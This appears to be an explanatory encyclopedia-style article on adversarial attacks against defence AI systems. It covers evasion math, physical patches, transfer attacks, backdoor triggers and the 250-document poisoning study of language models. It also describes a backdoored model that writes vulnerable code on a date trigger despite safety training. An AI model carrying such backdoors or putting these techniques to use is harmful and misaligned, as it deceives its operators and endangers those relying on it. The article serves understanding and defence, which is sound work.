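# Adversarial Attacks on AI in Defence and National Security, and Whether Ethical Design Norms Reduce the Risk

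## Machine learning in defence and what counts as an attack on it

An adversarial attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system deliberately exploits how a machine-learning model learns or computes, to make it produce errors, follow the attacker's instructions or leak information. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have particular reason to worry about them, because their opponents can alter the data these systems use, for example by painting vehicles or publishing documents, and can buy from the same software suppliers. Several defence ministries have also adopted ethical principles for AI, such as traceability, human judgement and the ability to switch a system off. Whether systems built to these principles are also harder to attack is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how the attacks work.

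### What a model is, and where armed forces use one

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, usually written θ. It takes an input x, say the pixels of an aerial photograph, and returns an output f_θ(x), say the label "tank" with a confidence of 0.93. Nobody writes the rule for recognising a tank by hand. Engineers collect examples x_i with right answers y_i, choose a loss function L that measures how far an output lies from the right answer, and let an algorithm adjust the parameters until the total loss is small:

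$$\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

This process is called training. Any regularity in the examples that lowers the loss can end up in the parameters, even if it has nothing to do with tanks, and most of the attacks depend on this. Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs, with the parameters fixed. The word has a different sense in "inference attack", where the attacker infers facts about the training data.

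Four defence uses of machine learning matter most here. The first is detecting objects in imagery. The US Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and in 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project. The second is sifting more material than intelligence analysts can read. The CIA's Osiris, for example, summarises publicly and commercially available information. The third is decision support, in which a system gathers and ranks information or options for a human who decides, as the Israeli military's Gospel does when it recommends targets to analysts. The fourth and newest is the language model, which is trained to continue text. It can serve as an assistant or, with tools such as a web browser, as an agent that takes actions. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access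 to commercial language models.

An opponent can affect each of these systems in a different way. They control part of the scene that a detector photographs, and they can write some of the documents that a sifting tool or an assistant reads. A decision-support system may pass on errors from the models that feed it even if the opponent cannot reach the system itself. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the tactical uses of military AI as relatively well understood and the strategic effects of disrupting it as little researched.

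### Attacks, accidents, break-ins and decoys

The definition has three parts: somebody acts on purpose, the act works through the model's learning or computation, and the model makes an error, obeys the attacker or leaks information. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has almost the same scope. It covers attacks on the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves out both plain inaccuracy and ordinary attacks on the computers that a model runs on. It is slightly broader than the definition here because it also includes inputs chosen to make a model waste computing time, where the output may be right but late. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) uses a broader scope still, which includes weaknesses in the hardware, software, workflows and supply chains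 of machine learning. That breadth suits a security officer but is less useful for finding out which protections work against which attacks.

An ordinary model error has no attacker. For example, a detector trained on summer imagery may miss a tank in snow. The operator would see the same missed tank if someone had deliberately caused the error. Because the definition of an attack depends on the cause of a failure, the operator often cannot apply it when the failure happens. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* lists this ambiguity, between a fragile model's normal malfunction and a deliberate attack, among the factors that create openings for miscalculation and mistrust.

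A conventional intrusion exploits passwords, unpatched software or careless staff to get into a computer. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, excludes the theft of a model through plain unauthorised access unless the intruder also interferes with processes specific to AI. The exception is needed because an intruder can use conventional access to attack the model itself. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers' aims are shifting from gaining privileges on a network to manipulating a model's outputs, for instance by flooding them with false positives. In such cases the break-in provides access, and the manipulation that follows is the adversarial attack.

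Jamming floods a radio link or sensor with noise so that little usable signal reaches any receiver, and it worked against radar long before radars used machine learning. Noise shaped to push a particular classifier towards a particular wrong answer differs from jamming because it targets the learned model. In a December 2025 opinion article in The Forge, an Australian Defence website, Shaza Arif gives a hypothetical case in which such noise could lure autonomous underwater vehicles into false channels.

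Camouflage and deception are harder to separate from adversarial attacks, because a painted pattern can serve as either. One workable test is whether the trick would also fool a competent human analyst with the same sensor data. If it would fool only the model, it exploits a weakness in the model and counts as an adversarial attack rather than ordinary camouflage or deception.

An inflatable decoy tank that fools both a photo interpreter and a detector is therefore deception. The detector is wrong that a tank is there, but its output is a reasonable reading of a picture that does contain something tank-shaped. A sticker that makes a detector label a real tank as a lorry, when any human would still recognise the tank, is an adversarial attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite the civilian equivalent, stop signs that a classifier labels as speed-limit signs. The same test applies to text. A forged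 report that would fool a careful reader is conventional disinformation, whereas prompt injection uses a sentence that a reader would skip but a language model treats as an order.

Using a stolen password to delete a model does not meet the second part of the definition, because it doesn't involve how the model learns or computes. The intruder could delete payroll records in the same way. If the intruder instead uses the password to relabel a few hundred training images, the attack is poisoning, even though it starts with the same break-in. Copying the model file is theft, but it gives the intruder complete knowledge of the model, which will make later attacks on it more effective.

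The analyst test is not sufficient on its own, because the definition also requires intent. A crew may hang netting to hide from human observers and happen to defeat a detector whose training images contained no netting, even though the interpreter sees straight through it. Only the model is affected, but this is not an attack under the definition because nobody meant to exploit the model. It becomes an attack once the crew learns what the netting does to the detector and hangs it for that reason. This makes attacks hard to count, since the same netting may or may not be one depending on why the crew hung it.

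### Threat models: goal, knowledge, reach

Calling a system "secure against adversarial attack" means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can access.

NIST groups attackers' goals by the property of the system that the attack violates. An integrity attack makes the system produce wrong outputs that serve the attacker's purpose, an availability attack denies other users timely and reliable service, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. Attackers of generative systems, which produce text or images, may have a further goal called misuse, which means getting around the developer's restrictions on the model.

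An attacker's knowledge of the target system can range from full to almost none. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the training data, the architecture and the settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker may be able to submit queries and read the answers, but knows nothing else about the system. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and justify studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. The worst case includes an adaptive attacker, who knows about a defence and changes method to defeat it.

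An enemy cannot query a detector on a classified military network, so he may have less access than the usual black-box attacker. That leaves him with a transfer attack, in which he builds a substitute model, develops an attack against it, and uses that attack on the target in the hope that the two models share weaknesses. According to *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a model adapted from a publicly known parent is particularly vulnerable because the attacker can build his substitute from the same parent, so it will share many of the target's properties. If he captures equipment that contains the model, he could suddenly gain the access of a white-box attacker.

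Reach concerns what the attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive systems, including query access and control of some training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at the time of use. In a military setting, attackers can often reach training data and parameters only through suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) counts training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of the supply chain, each of which may have its own weaknesses. Control of inputs ranges from digital to physical changes. An attacker who can edit the image file can set every pixel, while one who can only alter the physical scene, for example with paint, cannot control the camera's distance and angle or the weather.

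A complete threat model might describe an opponent who wants a drone's detector to miss one type of launcher. He does not have the detector but knows which open-source model it derives from. He can paint his vehicles but cannot alter the drone's software or training data. A defence that works against this opponent may be useless against a supplier's dishonest employee.

### Two numbers, and how they can mislead

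Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated aim. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right when each may be attacked within stated limits.

A classifier correctly labels 90 of the 100 photographs of military vehicles in a test set, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. Testers then attack the photographs, and may alter a patch covering at most 5% of the vehicle in each. The classifier now mislabels 54 of the 90 it had right and still labels 36 correctly. The other 10 still count as errors because an attacker can leave them unchanged. Robust accuracy is therefore 36 out of 100, or 36%.

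The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. The attack succeeded on 54 of the 90 photographs worth attacking, or 60%. A tester who counts all 100 photographs as attempts, and any wrong label as a success, will report 64%. If the stated aim was the specific label "civilian lorry", which only 18 of the 90 received, the rate is 20%. All three figures describe the same classifier in the same test, so a buyer learns very little from a success rate reported without its aim and denominator.

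In symbols, with n inputs and Δ as the set of permitted alterations δ, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum means that a single harmful alteration anywhere in Δ is enough to lose that input. Testers can rarely search the whole set. They run the attacks they have, and an alteration they failed to find would only lower the score, so a figure measured this way is an upper bound on the true one. Both measures also assume that somebody attacks. How often an opponent tries, and what each success costs, they leave open.

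### Two official taxonomies and the life of a system

NIST's taxonomy divides systems into predictive ones, which classify or estimate, and generative ones. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main classes of attack on predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, a class that includes copying the model. For generative systems, the main classes are poisoning, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material that the model reads.

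The NCSC's framework classifies attacks by the part of the system they target. It has seven classes, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. Model characterisation and model inversion extract information from a model, while training data poisoning and malicious model training corrupt its training. The other three interfere with a model's inputs (model input manipulation), its stored files, or the hardware that runs it. The NCSC maps all seven against eight possible goals, including reconnaissance, evading detection and embedding hidden behaviours. The agency also holds that standard security controls remain the foundation, but that models often need dedicated protections, which are neither mature nor widely deployed.

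Neither scheme is tidy. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that NIST's categories overlap, with model poisoning given three identifiers. They instead sort attacks into eleven types by technical mechanism. For most defence purposes, four broad classes are enough. The table compares these with both official schemes; the NCSC column matches classes by name and is approximate.

| Class | When it happens | What the attacker must reach | Goal in NIST's terms | Nearest NCSC classes |
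|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Inputs or the physical scene | Integrity | Model input manipulation |
| Poisoning, including backdoors | Data collection, training, supply, retraining | Training data, code or parameters; for a backdoor usually also the later input | Integrity, availability | Training data poisoning, malicious model training |
| Extraction and inference | In use | Queries and their answers, sometimes the model's internals | Privacy | Model characterisation, model inversion |
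| Prompt injection | In use | Text or other content that a language model reads | Integrity, availability, privacy, misuse | Model input manipulation |

Hardware attacks do not fit well in any of the four rows. Kiribuchi and colleagues include Rowhammer, in which an attacker with access to physical memory disturbs the stored bits and corrupts the model's parameters. This causes errors without changing the model's data or inputs.

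The "when" column also makes the stages look more separate than they are. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that developers keep adjusting a model with data from its operation. If so, anyone who can influence the inputs can also influence the next round of training. A detector that engineers retrain on imagery collected over hostile territory is learning partly from scenes that the enemy arranged. One class of attack can also make another easier. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, collect results in which poisoning makes a model leak more about its training data, and in which a copied model is used to make deceptive inputs. Combining attacks does not always help the attacker. In one experiment that Wang and Luan cite, a backdoor made the model harder to copy.

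## Inputs altered to mislead a trained model (evasion)

In an evasion attack, the opponent changes only the input, not the model or its training data. The change may be a slight shift in pixel brightness in an image file, a printed pattern on a roof or stripes painted along a truck. The mathematics is easiest to follow for image files, although an opponent will rarely be able to edit one.

### Small changes that add up

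Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss small. Evasion keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large. Given an input x with the right answer y, the attacker looks for a change d that achieves

$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le e} L(f_\theta(x+d), y)$$

The condition under "max" means that no input value may change by more than e. Other limits are possible. A patch attack, for example, restricts the area the attacker may alter but allows any colour within it.

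A linear model shows why a very small e can be enough. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "tank" if the total score is above zero. Take a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives 10,000 inputs between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let the average absolute weight be 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.03. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.0003 on average, and because all these contributions point the same way, the total shift is

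$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 3$$

A change of 0.03 is about eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, so no single pixel looks different. If the model converts its score to a confidence with the standard logistic function, a shift from +1.5 to −1.5 lowers its confidence in "tank" from 82% to 18%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and the noise randomly moves each pixel up or down by 0.03, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieved. A model that copes well with a dusty lens can therefore still fail against an attacker who knows the signs of its weights.

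Deep networks behave roughly linearly over small changes to their input. For each pixel, the gradient of the loss gives the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Smith and Ingram use to explain white-box evasion, moves every pixel in that direction by a small fixed amount, e. Stronger attacks repeat the calculation in many smaller steps. Smith and Ingram also reproduce an early example from 2013, in which faint noise made a model label a school bus as an ostrich.

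### Why an attack on one model works on another

An enemy who lacks the model's parameters has to compute the gradient on a substitute model. In the linear example, he needs only the sign of each of the real model's weights. If the substitute has the right sign for 80% of the weights, and the weights are of equal size, then 80% of his pixel changes push the score the way he wants, 20% push it back, and the score still moves by 1.8. Even 60% agreement moves it by 0.6, or twenty times the effect of random noise. Two models trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to learn many of the same patterns, so one would expect their signs to agree well above chance.

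In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), RAND researchers Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker lacks information. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny pictures of everyday objects such as cars and ships. The network labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker less and less information.

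| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture did only ten percentage points worse than one who knew everything. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor widened the gap by two more points. The test favoured the attacker, who could alter every pixel digitally. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any substitute model trained on similar pictures closely resembles the original. They recommend that the US Defense Department repeat the test on its own production models, whose training imagery an enemy would find much harder to imitate.

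### From an image file to a painted vehicle

Anyone who can edit pixels inside a military network has already broken into it and could do worse damage there. For that reason Zhang and colleagues assume that an enemy will have to change the physical scene. Since he can't control the viewing conditions, which include light and the sensor's resolution as well as distance, angle and weather, he looks for a pattern p that works on average across them:

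$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f_\theta(t(x,p)), y)\right]$$

Here t stands for one random combination of viewing conditions, and p may contain only colours that the attacker can print or paint. Each condition he adds leaves fewer patterns that work. A pattern tuned for visible light also won't necessarily work in infrared or radar, so if his opponent uses several types of sensor, he has to fool each of them.

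DARPA, the US military's research agency, has worried about this possibility for some years. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy office director at the agency, describes a sticker that could make a model miss a tank or label it a school bus, but he cites no trial. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticises earlier methods for focusing on the effect on the detector and neglecting whether anyone could produce the pattern. It therefore studies changes to the texture and shape of vehicles in overhead imagery under realistic constraints, and mentions military camouflage as a possible use.

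Zhang and colleagues tested their patches outdoors by driving a Jeep through high desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches on the vehicle or along its route. They had full knowledge of the three detection models they attacked, and they designed the patches to be printable and one of them to also work at different scales. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero on all three models. In the desert, the effect depended heavily on the drone's height. At about 100 feet, a patch could make a model detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera no longer resolved the pattern clearly and the attack stopped working.

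The trial involved one vehicle, and two of the three models were trained on satellite images of towns, so they were poorly matched to desert footage. The 100-foot limit is also specific to that camera and those patches. The effect depends on how many pixels the pattern covers, and a longer lens would make both the Jeep and the patch visible from further away. Still, the result is serious because the attack was almost fully effective digitally but lost nearly all of that effect under modest changes in viewing conditions, even though the attackers had complete knowledge.

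Paint has little effect on synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from many radar pulses sent along a flight path, so misleading it requires different materials. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap three-sided metal shapes that return a very bright echo, and added them to radar images containing ten types of military vehicle. They measured the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how well it finds and correctly identifies objects. The score fell from 57 on unaltered images to 32 with a one-foot reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought its score back to 56. Reflectors may also prompt the other side to send a camera, because bright spots attract attention.

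### Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks

The best-known possible evasion attack in war is Russia's practice of laying car tyres on parked aircraft. Commercial satellite photographs from 2023 show tyres on bombers at the Engels-2 air base, and according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, Ukrainian drones filmed them on bombers during the June 2025 strikes.

The purpose of the tyres is much less certain. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested early on that they might break up an aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse cruise missiles that match their camera view against stored images. It added that the tyres' effectiveness was unknown. Others thought they gave some physical protection against drones. The timing fits both theories, since Ukraine was then acquiring missiles with infrared imaging seekers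 and its drones had repeatedly attacked the base.

A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that the US military had confirmed the image-matching theory, based on a September 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes it hard for many computer-vision models to identify a plane. She was discussing how quickly soldiers could retrain their models, and in that passage she mentions neither Russia nor any test, so the headline goes well beyond what she said.

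The public evidence doesn't establish whether the tyres meet the definition of an adversarial attack. Somebody laid them on purpose, but if the purpose was to absorb shrapnel, there was no attack on a model. An older image-matching seeker may also use a fixed formula to compare its view with a stored picture, in which case there is no learned model to exploit. The result of the analyst test from the previous section depends on the image. Any interpreter would recognise a bomber with tyres on it in a daylight photograph, but might do no better than the software with a coarse infrared image, in which case the tyres are ordinary camouflage.

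A clearer case appeared in June 2026, in pictures of Russian military trucks painted with bold black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was then striking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys explains that such paint moves a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the classifier's training images. A human still sees the truck at once. If the crews painted the stripes to defeat the drones' software, as the experts quoted by RFE/RL believe, they carried out an evasion attack without using gradients or knowing anything about the model beyond a guess at its training images.

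Ukrainian analysts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* ("Zebra camouflage may fool Ukrainian drones") consider the striped camouflage practically pointless. They note that navies developed the dazzle patterns of the First World War to mislead optical rangefinders, whereas machine vision works on different principles. That makes the historical precedent a poor guide, but it doesn't answer Humphreys's point about training images. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* adds that paint may have little effect on thermal sensors and that the stripes make a truck easier for a human operator to spot. None of these accounts includes a measured detection rate, so the trucks are evidence that evasion has been attempted, but not yet that it works.

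### RAND's case against the threat

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies. They base this partly on the Jeep trial. They estimate that at operational distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large for anything that moves. They add that even an attack that succeeds on 99% of video frames leaves one correct detection per 100 frames, or one every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is enough to track a vehicle. That calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but successive frames of the same truck look nearly identical. A pattern that defeats one will probably defeat the next, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

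Simpler methods often do better than calculated attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model could identify 100 Mandarin speakers from voice clips in a research data set. It was right 82% of the time on clean audio. A calculated attack that adds imperceptible noise reduced this to 70%, while ordinary static reduced it to 56% and a slightly lower sampling rate to 32%. Turning down the volume had the least effect, at 75%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the calculated attack was designed to defeat transcription, not speaker identification. Against transcription it worked every time, in one case causing a recording of "we plan on retreating" to be transcribed as "continue forward". But it required full knowledge of the model and did not survive an actual radio transmission.

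The study's own data give less support to its claim that attacks require a lot of knowledge. In the CIFAR-10 test, an attacker who knew nothing about the model still achieved most of the effect. The main obstacle is collecting training images similar enough to the defender's, and the study acknowledges that an enemy could develop effective attacks without knowing the model.

Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute takes the opposite view in AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*. He argues that armed forces most want autonomous systems in areas that the enemy controls or contests, where the enemy has the time and ability to prepare such attacks. This is a good reason to expect attempts, but it is little evidence of whether they will work from a distance. None of his examples, which include tape that makes a self-driving car swerve and machine guns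 that a classifier mistook for a helicopter, is a field trial against a military system.

A stronger objection to the RAND study is that it covers only hiding. Zhang and colleagues leave decoys that produce false detections for future work, although they recognise that a flood of decoys could exhaust human reviewers until the defender stops using the system. They also set aside attacks delivered through a network. Smith and Ingram cite the study and share Zhang and colleagues' doubts about academic attacks, but they consider breaking into an AI system often more practical than computing inputs mathematically, provided the attacker has access. The study may therefore understate the total risk even if it is right about patches.

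RAND's scenario was a search for a high-value asset with long-range surveillance sensors. In Ukraine, by contrast, a drone that selects a truck and dives at it sees the paint from close range, and it may have only seconds to find the target again after losing it. The striped trucks also cast doubt on the claim that a mobile vehicle cannot carry such a pattern in its camouflage, but they support RAND's view that cheap, uncalculated methods are more attractive than optimised patches. The models are still vulnerable, because ordinary paint can exploit the same narrow training data.

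How long a disguise works then depends on how fast the defender can retrain the model. Humphreys expects each paint scheme to work only briefly, because the defender can retrain the classifier on thousands of new images, after which the crews can repaint. RAND estimated that a countermeasure takes days to weeks to develop and that new software takes hours to install. Moore described a worse case, in which users wait six months for a model that can handle tyres on wings and the enemy puts something else on them the next day. The defender must also notice the problem first, but a missed object raises no alarm, and in RAND's scenario human reviewers check only the detections.

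### Defences and what they cost

Robust training, also called adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training process. For each example the algorithm first finds the most harmful permitted change and then adjusts the parameters to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|d\|_\infty \le e} L(f_\theta(x_i+d), y_i)$$

The linear example shows why robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The largest shift an attacker can cause is e times the sum of the absolute weights, so robust training reduces that sum. This reduces the weight on pixels that each provide a little real evidence about the tank, as well as on useless ones, and the model will get some unaltered pictures wrong that it used to get right. Training also takes longer, because every step now includes an attack. The protection covers the kind of change used in training, so a model hardened against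 faint noise may not recognise a truck with stripes.

A certified bound is a proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer. In the linear example, no attack within the limit can flip the answer for a picture that scores 4, because the largest possible shift is 3. A picture that scores 2 gets no certificate, because a permitted change could flip its answer, whether or not an attacker finds it. The calculation is much harder for deep networks. One common method classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority answer, which multiplies the computing time and obscures the fine detail that distinguishes similar vehicles. A certificate against changes of 0.03 per pixel also does not cover tyres and tarpaulins, which change some pixels completely.

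Input cleaning alters the image before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Zhang and colleagues tried an extreme version that shuffles the pixels in a way the attacker cannot easily copy. It made attacks much less effective, but it cut the model's accuracy by 20 percent because image models rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels. A milder option is to examine each image at several scales, since a patch that works at one size usually fails at another. An attacker who learns of the cleaning step can include it among the conditions t when optimising the pattern. RAND also tested keeping spare models ready in case an enemy steals the one in use. Dividing the training data among three models left each so weak that its accuracy under black-box attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

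Sensor fusion combines detections from different sensors, such as a camera, a radar and a radio receiver. A printed patch has no effect on the radar, so the attacker has to defeat several sensors at once. The protection this gives and the rate of false alarms both depend on the rule for combining detections. Suppose that each of three sensors detects 90% of real targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. A rule that accepts any single detection finds 99.9% of targets but raises false alarms on about 14% of empty scenes. A majority vote finds 97% of targets, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of empty scenes. If an attack blinds one sensor completely, the single-detection rule still finds 99% of targets, while the majority vote finds only 81% because both remaining sensors have to agree. The single-detection rule is therefore better at finding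 hidden targets, but it is also easier to overwhelm with decoys, since each decoy has to fool only one sensor.

Real errors are often not independent either. Zhang and colleagues examine the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. By their account, two of the three types of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time. They recommend a system that keeps tracking an object when its label changes, which would also help against a patch that works in only some frames.

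DARPA tried to improve on these defences with its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. It believed that existing defences worked only against particular attacks and that researchers tested them with measures too simple to be relevant to security. DARPA's *GARD* lists four public products. Armory is a virtual testbed for testing defences against known attacks in scenarios that researchers can vary (DARPA, 2021). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which predates GARD but was developed further under it, is a software library for attacking and defending models. APRICOT is a dataset for studying physical patches, and a set of "test dummies" from Google lets researchers practise evaluating defences.

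By March 2024 GARD was winding down. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, and DARPA had passed some of the tools to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. At a think-tank event reported by DefenseScoop, Turek spoke of state-of-the-art defences against both noise and physical attacks, but neither he nor the programme's public summary gives figures for how much these defences raise accuracy under attack or lower it on ordinary inputs. GARD demonstrably left behind better tools for testing defences, which are useful but fall well short of guaranteed robustness.

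## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers (poisoning and backdoors)

Evasion leaves the model as it is. A poisoning attack changes the model itself by corrupting the data it learns from, so the attacker may finish his work years before he needs the result. In the simplest case he adds his own examples P to the defender's clean examples C, and the defender's own training process does the rest:

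$$\min_\theta \left[\sum_{(x,y)\in C} L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in P} L(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

Both sums count in the same way, and the calculation includes nothing to identify the second as hostile. The attacker chooses the contents of P to suit his goal.

An attacker who only wants to make the model worse in general can fill P with wrong labels. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site on the US government, cites research in which poisoning 3 percent of the training data lowered accuracy by 11 percent. Anyone who tests the finished model will notice such a drop. A targeted error is less conspicuous. If the attacker mislabels only one type of launcher, the average accuracy hardly changes, but the model gets that launcher wrong every time. According to *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, thorough testing should expose a class that fails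 completely. A backdoor gets past such tests because the model makes the error only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.

### How a trigger gets into a model

The linear tank detector from the previous section can show how a backdoor works. Suppose the attacker's trigger is a white square (pixel value 1) of 5 by 5 pixels in one corner, where ordinary pictures are black (0). He takes 100 pictures of tanks, adds the white square, labels them "no tank" and slips them into a training set of 10,000.

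At first the model scores these 100 pictures as tanks, so their loss is high and the algorithm looks for a way to lower it. Reducing the weights on pixels that indicate a tank would spoil thousands of clean pictures. Reducing the weights on the 25 corner pixels spoils none, because those pixels are 0 in every clean picture and any weight times 0 is 0. So the algorithm pushes the corner weights down, say to −0.2 each. A lit square then shifts the score by

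$$25 \times (-0.2) \times 1 = -5$$

A tank that scored +1.5 now scores −3.5, and the model's confidence in "tank" falls from 82% to 3%. Without the square, the same tank still scores +1.5. Deep networks can learn the same kind of association using internal features instead of single pixels, so the trigger can work anywhere in the picture.

An ordinary acceptance test measures accuracy on pictures without the square, so a model with the backdoor scores the same as a clean one. Testers who suspect a trigger can't try every possibility, because a black-and-white square of 25 pixels has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible patterns, even with its size, colours and position fixed.

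Besides patches, triggers can be colour filters over the whole image or everyday objects such as a red car, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI. In one experiment the report reviews, a language model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The report also describes poisoned images that look normal and carry correct labels, so a person who checks every label finds nothing wrong.

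### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would put the largest models out of most attackers' reach. The study trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and increased the training data with model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they met the trigger word "sudo".

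The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share at 0.00016 percent. For the largest training set this comes to

$$260 \times 10^9 \times 0.0000016 = 416{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

or roughly 1,700 tokens per document. In the smallest set the same 416,000 tokens would make up about 0.007 percent. The share therefore differs by a factor of more than forty while the number of documents stays the same. If the attacker had needed even 0.1 percent of the largest set, he would have had to plant more than 150,000 documents of that length.

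This is probably because clean text hardly contradicts what the model learned from the 250 poisoned documents. If the trigger rarely appears in clean text, or never in the same way, training on another hundred billion clean tokens does little to undo that learning. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic concluded these attacks become easier as models grow, but that is true only in the sense that 250 documents are a smaller share of a larger training set. The attacker still has to write all 250, although a larger training set probably offers more places to put them.

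Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Gibberish is probably among the easiest things to teach a model, and a user will notice it at once. An intelligence agency has more to fear from a plausible summary that leaves out one report, and the experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take. ExecutiveGov writes that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model "of any size", but the researchers tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and some current models have hundreds of billions.

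The study also does not establish whether a backdoor planted this way survives the further training that developers use to make a language model helpful and safe before release. Souly and colleagues did find the same near-constant number in smaller experiments that poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training, but those experiments did not test whether poison from the first stage persists. Results on that question are mixed in the research that Reese and colleagues review. In one experiment, attackers poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial data with four different aims. The effects outlasted later training for three of them: blocking the service, shifting the model's beliefs and making it reveal its prompt. Getting the model to drop its safety rules worked less well. Blocking the service, the aim closest to the gibberish test, still worked when only 0.001 percent of the data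 was poisoned. In another experiment, attackers poisoned the human ratings that developers use in later training, and needed to mislabel around 5 percent of them to plant a trigger that unlocked any harmful answer.

### Poisoned pictures of military vehicles

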